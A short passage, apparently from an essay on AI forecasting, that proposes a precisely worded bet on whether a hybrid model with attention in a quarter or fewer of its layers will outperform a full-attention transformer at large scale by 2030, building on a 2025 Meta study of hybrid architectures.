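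In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025) at Meta systematically compared ways to combine attention with state-space layers, noting that developers had not clearly shared such comparisons. A successor to the Frankle and Rush wager on network designs could build on this work: "By December 31, 2030, will a public study train a full-attention transformer and a model with attention in at most a quarter of its layers on the same data, with at least 10²⁴ operations each, and find that the second has a lower prediction error and recalls details from long texts at least as well?" Two people could bet on this without first agreeing on what "Transformer-like" means. They would still need a rule for settling the bet if nobody runs the study, and a separate question about whether companies adopt the better design.
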